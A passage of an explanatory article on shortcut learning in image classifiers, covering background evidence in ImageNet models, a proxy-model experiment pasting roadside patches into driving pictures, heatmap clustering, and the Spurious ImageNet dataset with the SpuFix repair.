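new mean = −0.05 + 0.053 = 0.003

The answer changes from "no car" to "car". If the mean had started at −0.06, the same trash can would have left it just below zero. If it had started at −1, changing the answer would have taken 19 such patches. Under pure averaging, a single patch can change the answer only when the mean is already close to the threshold.

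A patch has more influence if it also changes the scores around it. In the car BagNet, the patches are 17 pixels wide but start about 8 pixels apart, so neighbouring patches overlap by about half. Rosenzweig and colleagues note that inserting a patch creates new edges in the neighbouring patches, which slightly alters their scores. If the eight surrounding scores each rose by 3, the total increase would be 34.5 instead of 10.5, and the mean would rise by 0.174. In a network with larger receptive fields, one patch can affect much more of the grid.

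Weak evidence can also have a large effect if it covers many patches. A kerb that runs through all 18 columns and raises one score in each by 1 increases the mean by 0.091, more than the trash can did on its own. Averaging can also hide a small object. If a distant car fills two patches with scores of 10 and the other 196 patches score −0.2, the mean is about −0.10 and the classifier misses the car. Karjauv suggests that this dilution causes many of the errors on ImageNet-A, a collection of unaltered photographs that classifiers find difficult.

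### Background evidence in trained classifiers

Karjauv used the averaging identity to measure how often the background of a picture contains evidence for its class. The study covered five classifiers trained on ImageNet, all with global average pooling and a 7 × 7 grid. Three of them, EfficientNet, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt, are convolutional networks. Swin is a transformer, a design that exchanges information between distant parts of a picture, and MaxViT combines the two.

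ImageNet's validation pictures come with boxes drawn around the labelled objects. Karjauv counted cells that overlapped a box as object cells and the rest as background cells. Each classifier then processed the original picture, one with everything outside the boxes covered, and one with everything inside them covered. The table gives the share of pictures in which at least one background cell had its highest score for the labelled class.

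| Classifier | Object visible | Object covered |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% |

With the object covered, some part of the background still indicated the correct class in roughly a quarter to more than a third of the pictures. At least one object cell indicated the correct class in over 93% of the original pictures, and covering the background changed the share of object cells that gave the correct class by less than two percentage points.

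The figures in the table do not show how often context alone produces the final answer. One background cell was enough for a picture to count, but that cell contributes only 1/49 of the class score. The evidence may therefore be spurious in the sense of Neuhaus and colleagues without being harmful. The classifiers also have no "background" class, so even a cell that shows only grass scores highest for one of the 1,000 classes. Karjauv tried to filter out such cells by keeping only those that resembled typical object cells. For ConvNeXt, this reduced the share of pictures with background hits from 55.2% to 45.4%, but also the share of correct object cells from 58.3% to 54.1%.

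For some classes, the context was nearly enough to identify the class. With the object covered, all five classifiers still predicted "web site" from the background in every test picture of that class. This may be due more to the boxes than to shortcuts, because the part of a web page outside a box is still a web page. "Yellow lady's slipper", an orchid, also reached 100% for MaxViT and ConvNeXt. "Basketball" and "bearskin", the tall fur hat of some ceremonial guards, both reached 98% for MaxViT and 96% for Swin. For "bearskin", the evidence seemed to come from the guards' uniforms. In a separate vision transformer, "volleyball" reached 95.9%. ImageNet has only 50 validation pictures per class, so one picture changes these rates by about two points.

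Karjauv also tested ten encoders on COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with 80 kinds of object. An encoder is the part of a network that turns a picture into features. These encoders had learned from unlabelled pictures or from pictures with text. Karjauv froze their weights and trained only a linear layer on top. With the labelled object covered, at least one background cell still indicated its class in 53.1% to 84.2% of the pictures.

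These rates are much higher than those on ImageNet, but the two sets are not directly comparable. About 60% of the COCO training pictures contained several classes, and each was labelled with one of them at random. A picture of a dog on a sofa could therefore train the linear layer to treat parts of the dog as evidence for "sofa". COCO also marks objects by their outlines instead of boxes, so covering an object can leave a recognisable silhouette. The transformer version of DINOv1, an early encoder trained without labels, had the highest rate. Only 16.1% of its object cells gave a correct class, so its predictions for individual cells are a poor guide to what those cells show.

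### Object information in the background cells of transformers

When the object was visible, the transformers Swin and MaxViT found its class in the background of about 90% of the pictures. Covering the object lowered this share by more than 50 percentage points, compared with 6 to 31 points for the convolutional networks. Most of the evidence in the transformers' background cells apparently came from the object.

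A vision transformer divides a picture into patches and represents each one as a list of numbers called a token. Its layers use self-attention, which updates each token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. After several layers, the token for a patch of grass can contain information about the warthog standing on it. If a mask hides the warthog, the grass tokens can't receive that information. In one of Karjauv's examples, the classes predicted for the grass cells were then arbitrary.

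*What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) provides direct evidence of this mixing. Many transformers classify an image from an extra token, called the class token, rather than from an average of the patch tokens. When the researchers instead used the final token of a single patch, accuracy on the validation images still averaged 75.75% across all patches. They concluded that the last layer spreads roughly the same information to every token.

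The amount of mixing may depend on how the network was trained. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that classifiers trained on single patch tokens did well for a transformer with global average pooling but poorly for one with a class token, probably because the class-token network's tokens remained more local. Classifiers trained on single cells of a ResNet-50 also did well, so convolutional networks spread information too. Karjauv's results for a class-token transformer fit the 2022 paper better. That transformer's background cells indicated the class in 86.2% of the pictures when the object was visible and in 24.4% when it was covered.

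Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, tested whether transformers need the background patches that carry this information. They compared the features of each patch with the network's summary of the whole picture. The patch most similar to the summary lay inside the object's box in 68.4% of pictures for a ResNet but only 42.7% for a vision transformer. They then masked patches in the input picture, starting with the most similar, most of which showed background. Masking more than half of all patches in this order did not reduce accuracy and sometimes raised it slightly. Masking the least similar patches first lowered accuracy by up to 60 points.

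A high score in a transformer's background cell is therefore weak evidence that the network relies on the background, because the cell may hold only information from the object. Shi and colleagues call this effect a shortcut, but they mean a way of storing information inside the network, not a cue in the image such as a kerb.

They attribute the effect partly to labels that describe only the whole picture and partly to unrestricted attention. When they limited attention to small windows in every layer of a smaller transformer, the most similar patch lay on the object in 59.8% of pictures, up from 50.1%. Accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%, so the network had also been using long-range attention to recognise objects.

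### When the mask changes the score

Covering the object removes its information from the background cells, but it also adds a new shape to the picture. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that blacking out pixels can push a classifier towards unrelated classes and make it rely less on the rest of the picture. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reproduces an example in which researchers blacked out different regions of a picture of a flatworm. A ResNet-50 then predicted classes such as "crossword puzzle" and "jigsaw puzzle", apparently because of the pattern of black squares, while a transformer kept its original prediction or changed it to a reasonable alternative. With transformers, researchers can drop the tokens of the hidden region instead of painting over it, which greatly reduces the bias.

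Masking an object can also increase the evidence for its class. Karjauv found that, for some classes, a ResNet-50 indicated the class in the background more often after the object was masked. The rate rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, from 33.3% to 66.7% for the garden spider, and from 32.7% to 55.1% for the tench. One possible explanation is that the visible object partly suppresses evidence from its usual surroundings.

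Karjauv examined this explanation with one picture of a garden spider on its web. In the original picture, the ResNet-50 labeled the cells on the spider "garden spider" and the cells around it "spider web". After Karjauv covered the spider, several nearby web cells switched to "garden spider". If the network was using the web as a substitute for the missing spider, removing the spider without a mask should have had the same effect.

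Karjauv used an image generator to replace the spider with more web, and the cells there gave "spider web". When Karjauv placed the original mask on this spider-free picture, some of the background cells switched to "garden spider" again, and changing the mask's colour made no difference. The mask, rather than the absence of the spider, caused the switch in this picture. The receptive fields of nearby cells include the edge of the mask, so the mask can affect their scores, but Karjauv could not explain why it favoured the class of the hidden animal. A compact shape in the middle of a web may resemble a spider to the network, but the experiment did not test this.

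The garden spider is a single case, so it does not show how often masks have this effect. But the rates of 24.6% to 37.9% come from the same kind of covering, so they include some effect of the masks as well as of context. The masks could have raised the rates, as they did for the spider's web, or lowered them by pushing cells towards unrelated classes, as with the flatworm.

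## Shortcut patches in a car classifier: one experiment in full

A mask over an object can itself change the class score. A researcher can avoid masks by adding context to a picture without a car, such as a second copy of a trash can that already stands at the roadside. If the classifier then switches to "car", the switch can't be explained by a car in the picture. Rosenzweig and colleagues at the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS ran this test for a study they presented at a workshop of CVPR 2021, a large computer vision conference. Because a pasted patch adds edges that weren't in the scene before, the experiment also needed controls.

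The proposed method is for people who must check a classifier without access to its inner workings, such as an auditor or a company that buys the classifier from a supplier. They can submit pictures and read the answers, but they can't see the weights or the patch scores. Researchers call such a system a black box. The testers train a second network on the same task, called the proxy model, which is easy to inspect. They search it for shortcuts and try those shortcuts on the black box. The method requires the black box's training pictures, which a supplier may not want to share.

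### The driving pictures and the two networks

The pictures came from the Audi Autonomous Driving Dataset, which Geyer, Kassahun and colleagues (2020) describe in *A2D2*. They recorded it on motorways, country roads and city streets in southern Germany, using an Audi with six cameras on its roof. The dataset has 41,277 labelled pictures, 31,448 of them from the camera facing straight ahead. Each picture has a segmentation mask, which assigns every pixel to one of 38 classes, such as "car", "sidewalk", "curbstone" or "nature object".

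Rosenzweig and colleagues deliberately trained the networks with only one label per picture. They labelled a picture "car" if cars made up at least 2% of its pixels and "no car" if cars made up at most 0.3%, and they dropped every picture in between. The networks were not given the masks marking which pixels belonged to cars, so the researchers could use the masks later to check whether a patch contained part of a car.

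They also shrank the pictures to 100 by 160 pixels, or 16,000 pixels in total. At that size, the two thresholds are 320 and 48 pixels, so a "no car" picture can still contain a distant car of about 7 by 7 pixels. A patch of 17 by 17 pixels has 289 pixels and covers about a tenth of the picture's width and a sixth of its height.

The black box was a ResNet-50 that the researchers trained themselves but then treated as a network they could only query. The proxy was a BagNet with 17-pixel patches, whose patch scores can be read off directly. They trained both networks on the same pictures for 150 passes, with the same loss and learning rate, and only the batch size differed. The ResNet was right on 97.48% of the test pictures and the BagNet on 96.95%. Their F1 scores, which combine the share of "car" answers that are correct with the share of cars found, were 0.9556 and 0.9455.

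Neighbouring pictures from one drive can look almost identical, so randomly splitting single pictures would have put near-copies of the training pictures into the test set. To avoid this, the researchers cut each recorded sequence into three equal parts and randomly assigned whole parts, 80% to training and 20% to testing. According to the dataset's readme file, *Semantic Segmentation*, the labelled pictures come from 23 recorded scenes. If these are the sequences the researchers cut, there were 69 parts. About 14 would have been in the test set, nearly all with another part of the same drive in the training set. The 97% accuracy therefore applies to new stretches of familiar drives and may not hold in a new city.

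### Finding and testing the patches

The procedure has six steps:

1. Run the BagNet on every test picture and record its "car" score for each of the picture's 198 patches.
2. Find the 99% quantile of all these scores, which is the value that only 1% of them exceed, and keep the patches above it.
3. Look up each remaining patch in the segmentation mask and discard it if that area contains any part of a car. The patches that are left are the patch shortcuts.
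4. Keep only the pictures that at least one of the two networks correctly labelled "no car".
5. Copy each patch shortcut to all 198 positions in its own picture, one position at a time. This produces 198 test pictures per patch.
6. Submit these pictures to the ResNet and count how often its answer changes from "no car" to "car".

The threshold in the second step applies to the whole test set, including pictures with cars. A piece of kerb passes only if the BagNet scores it among the top 1% of all patches, including those that show wheels and windscreens.

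For the third step, the researchers excluded cars and "related classes" without listing them. This matters for lorries, which have their own class in A2D2. A street with a lorry and no car counts as "no car". A network that mistakes part of a lorry for a car makes a different kind of error from one that reacts to a trash can.

In the fifth step, the original patch stays where it was, so the altered picture contains it twice. The experiment therefore measures the effect of a second copy in a new place. Measuring what the kerb contributes from its usual place would require removing it. One of the 198 positions is the patch's own, where copying it changes nothing.

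### The content and origin of the patches

Many of the patch shortcuts belonged to the mask classes "nature object" (mostly vegetation), "building" or "obstacle/trash". Besides the trash cans and the kerb, the published examples include part of a building's windows, which the BagNet apparently confused with part of a car. Rosenzweig and colleagues also noticed that edges were common in the patches.

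The researchers give no counts for the classes, so it is hard to tell which kind of context misled the BagNet most. Vegetation may be frequent among the shortcuts because it is frequent in the pictures. "Nature object" comes first in Geyer and colleagues' chart of pixels per class, ahead of sky, road surface and buildings. The class names are also coarse, because the researchers named a patch with several classes and no car after the class with the most pixels. A "nature object" patch could therefore include a strip of kerb or a pole in front of a hedge.

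The patches came mainly from two triangular regions of the picture, one on each side of the road. When a camera looks straight down a street, kerbs, parked cars, hedges and house fronts appear in these regions. This fits the explanation that the shortcut comes from co-occurrence in training images, because kerbs, hedges and house fronts are often close to parked cars.

### False positives before and after the insertion

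The first set of results compares the classifier's outputs on the original and altered pictures. The figures for the altered pictures are averages over all insertion positions.

| Network | Actual content | Answered "car" before | Answered "car" after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No car | 10% | 20% |
| ResNet | Car | 100% | 100% |
| BagNet | No car | 37% | 65% |
| BagNet | Car | 99% | 100% |

The ResNet's false positives doubled, although it had played no part in choosing the patches. The BagNet's rose by 28 percentage points, which is less surprising, since the researchers had picked the patches for their high BagNet scores. Pictures with cars could hardly change, because almost all of them already had the answer "car". (By the definition in the fourth step, the set should contain no pictures with cars at all, so the exact make-up of the set in this table is unclear.)

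Even before any insertion, the ResNet gave a false positive for 10% of the pictures in which the BagNet had found a shortcut patch. Across all test pictures without a car, its accuracy and F1 score imply a false positive rate of at most about 3.5%, if the F1 score refers to the class "car", as is usual. The 10% is about three times as high.

These pictures had nothing pasted into them, so artificial edges cannot explain the difference. The result is still only a correlation, because streets that contain a misleading kerb may also contain a lorry or a distant car, and either could have misled both networks. But it is the closest the study comes to testing for a harmful cue in the sense of Neuhaus and colleagues.

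### Random, averaged and shuffled patches

A pasted patch can change the classifier's prediction for reasons unrelated to what the patch shows. It covers part of the scene, perhaps a stretch of empty road that counted as evidence for "no car", and it adds four edges. Rosenzweig and colleagues used three other kinds of patch to estimate how much of the effect comes from covering the scene and adding edges.

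The first kind was a random "no car" patch, taken from the same pictures and from "the 50% logit quantile" of the BagNet's scores. The researchers don't explain whether the quantile means patches near the median or all patches on one side of it. For the second kind, they replaced every pixel of a shortcut patch with the patch's average colour. For the third, they shuffled the pixels of a shortcut patch, which keeps its colours but destroys its shapes.

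The table shows how many of the 198 insertions changed the answer to "car", per picture. The comparison used patches from 96 pictures.

| Inserted patch | ResNet, mean | Share of 198 | ResNet, median | BagNet, mean | Share of 198 | BagNet, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut patch | 20.59 | 10.4% | 17.00 | 67.42 | 34.1% | 28.50 |
| Random "no car" patch | 11.86 | 6.0% | 7.00 | 10.65 | 5.4% | 1.00 |
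| Shortcut patch, averaged | 7.98 | 4.0% | 1.67 | 16.84 | 8.5% | 3.50 |
| Shortcut patch, shuffled | 5.27 | 2.7% | 1.25 | 12.24 | 6.2% | 1.00 |

For the ResNet, the share of 10.4% roughly matches the earlier rise in false positives from 10% to 20%. Even the shortcut patches failed to change the answer at about nine positions out of ten, probably because few pictures were close enough to the threshold for one patch to move them across it.

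For the BagNet, the mean is more than twice the median, so a minority of pictures account for most of the successes. A BagNet ignores position, so a patch probably changes the answer in most positions if the picture's score is close to the threshold, and in almost none otherwise.

Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude that most of the effect comes from the meaning of the patch, and a smaller part from edges and other artefacts. The ResNet's results support the claim about artefacts fairly well. On average, a plain square succeeded 39% as often as a shortcut patch, and a shuffled patch 26% as often. The medians are lower still, and in half of the pictures a plain square changed the answer at fewer than two positions on average.

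The claim about meaning is weaker, because random patches with their content intact achieved 58% of the shortcut patches' successes. The mean of 20.59 can be built up in steps:

plain square: 7.98

extra successes with a random intact patch: 11.86 − 7.98 = 3.88

extra successes with a shortcut patch: 20.59 − 11.86 = 8.73

On this rough calculation, only 8.73 of the 20.59 successes, or 42%, depend on choosing the patch by its BagNet score. The medians support the paper's conclusion more strongly, because random patches reach only 41% of the shortcut patches' level and the choice of patch accounts for the other 59%. The steps are also not strictly additive, because the plain squares had the colours of shortcut patches, not of random ones.

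The 42% is also hard to interpret. A random patch can show a fence or a kerb, and the ResNet may have learned shortcuts that the BagNet didn't. Some random patches would then have succeeded because of what they show, and 42% would underestimate the role of meaning. But the shortcut patches often contained strong edges, and shuffling or averaging destroys those edges along with the trash can. A network that responds to any sharp contour of the right size could produce the same results without having learned anything about trash cans. The study didn't test random patches with equally strong edges, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

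The authors write that averaging and shuffling the shortcut patches reduced the successes even below those of random patches. This is true of the ResNet, but with the BagNet both altered versions had more successes on average (16.84 and 12.24) than the random patches (10.65). A plain square in the average colour of a shortcut patch thus misled the BagNet more often than a random piece of the actual street, so the BagNet may rely partly on colour when it classifies an image as "car".

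The proxy saves an auditor a modest amount of work. With shortcut patches, the ResNet gave one false positive for about every 10 altered pictures, compared with one for every 17 with random patches. To get this saving, the auditor has to train a second network and obtain segmentation masks. Rosenzweig and colleagues suggest that a person could look through clusters of high-scoring patches instead of using the masks. They also expect that a proxy trained to imitate the black box's answers would find shortcuts that transfer better, but they didn't try this.

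### Where in the picture the insertions worked

The ResNet was very sensitive to patches in the lower part of the picture and hardly affected by patches above street level. Patches were most effective in the lower left, where oncoming traffic appears on German roads. The shortcut patches came from the sides of the road, so many of the successful insertions put a piece of roadside where it doesn't belong, such as a trash can in the oncoming lane.

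The ResNet may have learned the rule "something stands on the road, so there is a car", though the authors do not discuss this interpretation. The rule would usually have been right in the training pictures, since cars are the most numerous road users in A2D2. It would explain why random patches, and sometimes even plain squares, changed the answer, and why patches in the sky did not. It could also explain why the shortcut patches worked better, if their strong edges make them look more like solid objects.

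Such a rule would still be a shortcut, but not the one the trash cans and kerbs suggest. It might lead a network to classify a fallen branch on the road as a car, but not an empty street with a kerb in its usual place. To find out which rule the ResNet had learned, someone could remove kerbs from their original places and see whether the false positives disappear, or paste the patches only at the roadside.

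A BagNet cannot have learned a rule about places on the road, because its patch scores ignore position. The BagNet and the ResNet may therefore have reacted to the same patches for different reasons. The proxy method is limited in general because a BagNet can suggest only shortcuts that fit into a single small patch.

Rosenzweig and colleagues report that the shortcut patches depended less on position than the random patches did, and take this as a sign that the shortcut patches carry information relevant to the ResNet. But they tried each patch exactly once at each position, so a patch with more successes necessarily succeeded at more positions. The wider spread across positions is therefore largely the same finding as the higher mean.

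### How far the result carries

Rosenzweig and colleagues call their classifier a toy task and recommend tests on other datasets, harder tasks and other black boxes. The study covers one class and one queried network, whose design is similar to the proxy's, since a BagNet is a modified ResNet-50. Two networks with similar designs and the same training pictures are likely to share some errors. Someone who tests a supplier's transformer with a BagNet can't assume that as many shortcuts will transfer.

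The comparison of the four kinds of patch is based on 96 pictures, and the paper reports no confidence intervals. The large number of altered pictures doesn't make up for the small sample, because 198 versions of one street scene are not independent observations. If the 96 pictures came from about 14 parts of drives, many of them may show similar streets. The gap between 20.59 and 5.27 is unlikely to be due to chance, but the exact shares are uncertain.

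The researchers found and tested the patches on the same pictures. This makes the effect on the BagNet look larger than it would on new pictures, because they chose the patches for their high BagNet scores on those pictures. The ResNet's results have much less of this bias, or none. But they put each patch back only into the picture it came from, so the experiment cannot show whether a trash can from one street would make the ResNet classify a picture of another street as "car".

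Because the test set comes from the same drives as the training set, the experiment also cannot show whether the shortcuts belong to streets in general or only to those drives. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026) reports an example of the second possibility in radar images. A network had to identify the type of a vehicle from images in which the vehicle itself was blanked out. It was right on 75.6% of images from the places in its training set but only 6.9% of images from new places, so most of what it had learned about the background was useless elsewhere. Kerbs and trash cans probably vary less from town to town than the ground does in radar images, so the car classifier's shortcuts may carry over better.

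### Later experiments with pasted patches and driving pictures

The experiment appears to have no published replication or direct extension. Some later studies used controls that it lacked or tested a related question on driving pictures.

One missing control is a patch that shows part of a real car, such as a wheel. For a trash can, 20.59 would be a remarkably high number if a wheel also changed the ResNet's answer at only 25 positions, but not if the wheel changed it at 150. Casper, Hariharan and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks*, made a similar comparison for an ImageNet classifier. They pasted natural image patches into pictures of one class to make the classifier predict another, similar class. Of 50,000 selected patches, 6.9% worked in at least half of the attempts. That was not far below the 10.4% for patches cut from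 the centre of pictures of the target class, where the patches probably showed the object itself.

The same method worked much less well when the classes were dissimilar. When Casper and colleagues tried to turn items of clothing into vehicles, street signs or traffic lights, only one of 1,000 natural patches worked in at least half of the pictures. A street without a car looks much like a street with one, so the A2D2 classifier is probably closer to the case of similar classes, where the method worked better.

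Another useful control is a second network that never learned the link between patch and class. *Stable but Wrong* (2026) used this control on 9,000 pictures without automobiles from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Adding a marker patch changed 33.5% of the answers of a network that associated it with automobiles, but only 1.2% of the answers of a paired clean network. The 1.2% estimates the effect of just covering pixels and adding edges. A clean network is harder to produce for kerbs than for an artificial marker, because it would require training a second ResNet on streets where kerbs and trash cans are equally common with and without cars.

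Experiments on driving pictures have also tested the opposite error, in which a network misses a car because its usual surroundings are gone. Son, Almutairi and Kusari (2024), in *Quantifying Context Bias in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection*, studied object detectors, which mark the position of each car instead of labelling the whole picture. They took a detector trained on Cityscapes, another collection of German street pictures, and set its internal features to zero wherever the picture showed road. This harmed vehicle detection much more than doing the same to the sky, especially for small vehicles. In an example from a driving simulator, a different detector found three of four vehicles in the normal picture but only one after the researchers masked the road.

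The effect varied between datasets. In Cityscapes, most kinds of object depended more on the road than on any other part of the background, while in a set of 200 KITTI pictures the most important part was vegetation. In Virtual KITTI, a synthetic dataset, removing any one kind of background changed at most about 3% of the car detections.

Son and colleagues also note that deeper layers mix object and background, so zeroing the features of the road next to a car may remove some evidence from the car too, especially when the car is small. A detector that misses a car when the road's features are zeroed will not necessarily report one on an empty road, so these experiments neither confirm nor contradict the false positives that the trash cans and kerbs caused in A2D2.

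## Finding shortcuts in general-purpose classifiers

Rosenzweig and colleagues could discard every patch that showed part of a car because A2D2 assigns each pixel to a class. Few datasets have such detailed labels. ImageNet has more than a million training pictures, and nobody has outlined every object in them. People looking for shortcuts in an ImageNet classifier also usually don't know which cues to expect. Several methods therefore start from the trained network and use its internal values or predictions to select pictures and cues for a person to inspect.

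### Heatmaps and the horse classifier

A heatmap marks the parts of a picture that contributed most to a class score. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, computed heatmaps with a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. It starts with the class score and passes it back through the classifier layer by layer, and each unit divides its share among the inputs that activated it. Every pixel p ends up with a relevance R_p, and together these add up to the score:

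Σ R_p = class score

The researchers compared a neural network with a classifier that used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of many small image regions. Both were trained on pictures from PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs. Both did well on the test pictures of horses, but their heatmaps for a picture of a horse and rider differed. The neural network's relevance lay on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's lay mostly on a tag in the lower left corner naming the source of the photograph. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and it was distinctive of that class.

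Lapuschkin and colleagues checked the heatmap by editing the pictures. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's evidence for "horse" but had almost no effect on the neural network. When they added a tag to a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". The Ferrari test is the stronger evidence that this classifier relied on the tag, because the picture contained no horse.

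Reading heatmaps one by one takes a long time, so the researchers also grouped them automatically with a method they call spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy). It computes a heatmap for every picture of a class and clusters similar heatmaps, and a person then inspects the clusters. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for "horse" formed four clusters. The heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider in one cluster, wooden hurdles and other riding equipment in another, and the source tag in the remaining two, one for upright pictures and one for wide ones.

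SpRAy also revealed a cue that people had missed when they looked through the neural network's heatmaps for all 20 classes. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the others at the edges. In aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, like the sky next to it, and the network had learned to use it as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

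*Exposing Image Classifier Shortcuts with Counterfactual Frequency (CoF) Tables* objects that SpRAy groups heatmaps more by the position of the evidence than by its content. In a test with handwritten digits placed in the four corners of a picture, the clusters followed the corners rather than the shapes of the digits. The horse results fit this objection, since a single cue, the tag, formed two clusters. A trash can, which may stand anywhere along a street, would probably be harder to find this way than a tag in a fixed corner.

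### Splitting a class score into components

Neuhaus and colleagues grouped pictures by the features a network detects anywhere in them. They ran a separate principal component analysis (PCA) on each ImageNet class. PCA finds the directions in which a set of points varies most.

The class score of a ResNet-50 is a weighted sum of 2,048 features plus a constant b. Write ψ_j for the product of feature j and its weight for the class:

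class score = ψ_1 + ψ_2 + … + ψ_2048 + b

For the class "hummingbird", the researchers computed these products for every training picture of a hummingbird and subtracted their average. What remains for each picture is a list of deviations, d, which describes how it differs from the typical hummingbird picture. PCA then finds 2,048 perpendicular directions v_1, v_2 and so on, ordered by how much the pictures vary along them. Component l contributes the following amount to the class score:

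α_l = (sum of the entries of v_l) × (d · v_l)

The class score is the sum of all these contributions plus a term that is the same for every picture. Suppose there were only two features, with deviations d = (3, 1) and directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). The first component contributes 1.4 × 2.6 = 3.64 and the second 0.2 × 1.8 = 0.36. Together they make 4, the same as 3 + 1. PCA only divides the score differently, so that each part may correspond to a recognisable group of pictures.

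For hummingbirds, the second principal component responded to bird feeders. Whole feeders are visible in 15% of the class's training pictures, and parts of feeders in another 15%. PCA finds differences within a class, so it works well for cues like this that appear in only some of the pictures. If a cue appeared in the same way in every picture, subtracting the class average would remove most of it.

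To see what a component responds to, Neuhaus and colleagues start with a plain grey picture and adjust its pixels over 200 steps to make α_l as large as possible, within a limit on the total change. If the result shows a feeder and no bird, the component responds to the feeder. With an ordinary network, this procedure produces noise that a person can't interpret, so the researchers use a ResNet-50 trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are small computed changes that would mislead an ordinary network. With this kind of network, the procedure tends to produce recognisable shapes.

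No one could review 2,048 components for each of 1,000 classes. For each class, the researchers took the 128 components with the most variation and kept the ten whose visualisations the network assigned to the class with the highest probability. A person then looked at each visualisation, the five training pictures with the highest α_l, and heatmaps for all six. The person marked a component as spurious only if it met three conditions:

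1. The visualisation showed mainly an object that does not belong to the class.
2. The five training pictures consistently showed that object.
3. The heatmaps lay mostly outside the class object.

This took about 45 seconds per class, or 13 hours for all of ImageNet. The labeller, a machine-learning researcher, marked 337 components. A second person checked them and removed the doubtful ones, leaving 322 spurious features in 230 classes.

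The number of spurious features found depends on how strict the criteria are. Singla and Feizi had found 630 in 357 classes by examining the five most important single neurons of each class, but their broader definition includes features that cannot trigger the class on their own. For a direct comparison, Neuhaus and colleagues computed the top five components of Singla and Feizi's network. For "hummingbird", the five neurons responded to similar pictures and missed the feeder, while the components picked out several different groups of pictures, including those with feeders.

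### Photographs with the cue but not the object

Visualisations are artificial pictures, so the researchers also looked for real photographs that contained the cue without the object. They ranked the 9 million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by α_l. For each cue, they checked the 625 highest-ranked photographs that the robust ResNet-50 assigned to the class. They kept a photograph only if it did not show the object and three ordinary ImageNet classifiers also assigned it to the class.

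The search found 179 photographs that contained no freight car but that all four classifiers labelled "freight car" because of graffiti. In the published examples, the robust network gave "freight car" a probability of 79% to 97%. Photographs of eucalyptus and other plants were labelled "koala", with probabilities of 36% to 74%. One of them received this label even though it showed a grasshopper, which has its own ImageNet class.

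The search found 77 photographs for "hummingbird", many of them showing red flowers. Hummingbird feeders have parts that imitate flowers, but OpenImages contains few feeders, so the researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for more. The classifiers labelled these pictures "hummingbird" too.

These photographs contain no masks or pasted edges, so the artefacts that complicated the car experiment cannot explain the errors. Four networks of different designs made the same mistakes, which suggests that the cause is the training pictures they shared. But the researchers selected the photographs because the classifiers got them wrong, so the result shows only that graffiti can trigger the label "freight car" when no freight car is present, not how often ordinary pictures of graffiti do so.

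### Spurious ImageNet and SpuFix

Neuhaus and colleagues built a dataset called Spurious ImageNet to compare classifiers. It covers 100 of the 322 features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature, or 7,500 in all. For a photograph to be included, two people had to agree that it showed the cue and not the object, and at least two of the four classifiers had to give the wrong class.

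The score for each class is an AUC, in this case the probability that a classifier ranks a random test picture of the object above a random photograph that has the cue but not the object. The table gives the mean over the 100 classes for some of the classifiers, before and after a repair called SpuFix. ImageNet-1k is the usual version with 1,000 classes, ImageNet-21k is a larger version with about 21,000, and LAION-2B is a collection of about two billion captioned pictures from the web.

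| Classifier | Training data | Mean AUC | With SpuFix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50 | ImageNet-1k | 0.630 | 0.763 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 0.803 | 0.819 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 0.850 | 0.859 |
| VOLO-D5 | ImageNet-1k | 0.882 | 0.907 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 0.910 | 0.913 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k, then 1k | 0.917 | 0.925 |
| ViT-L CLIP | LAION-2B, then 1k | 0.912 | 0.914 |
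| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k only | 0.943 | 0.943 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k improved the score of ConvNeXt-L from 0.803 to 0.910 and that of ViT-B from 0.850 to 0.917. One likely reason is that ImageNet-21k has separate classes for flags, bird feeders and eucalyptus, so a network has to learn to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. Some classes hardly improved, including "flagpole", which classifiers still predicted from an American flag, and "bookshop", which they predicted from a shop front. Pretraining on larger collections of web pictures did not give better scores than ImageNet-21k.

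The researchers used the robust ResNet-50 to set the order in which they searched for photographs, and it was one of the four classifiers they used to select them, so its score of 0.630 is probably lower than it would be on independently chosen photographs. A classifier with a high AUC can also still make mistakes. If it gives "hummingbird" a probability of 0.95 for every hummingbird and 0.60 for every empty feeder, its AUC is a perfect 1, but it labels every feeder "hummingbird". The scores also cover only models from 2023 or earlier.

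SpuFix removes the contribution of each spurious component from the class score when that contribution is positive:

repaired score = class score − Σ max(α_l, 0)

The sum covers only the components that people marked as spurious for that class. Negative contributions stay, because they have a different meaning. The repair requires no retraining or new labels. To apply it to another network, the researchers look for the direction along which that network's features vary most closely with α_l across the class's training images, and remove the positive part along it.

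The robust ResNet-50 gained most, from 0.630 to 0.763, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell by 0.6 points. Neuhaus and colleagues regard part of this loss as desirable. Cropping often removes the object from test pictures of classes such as "puck" and "balance beam", so the network had been classifying them correctly only because of the context. A second robust ResNet-50 had similar results. The other classifiers gained at most 0.025 and lost at most 0.1 points of accuracy, so the repair transfers between networks less reliably than the shortcut does.

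### Removing tokens from a vision transformer

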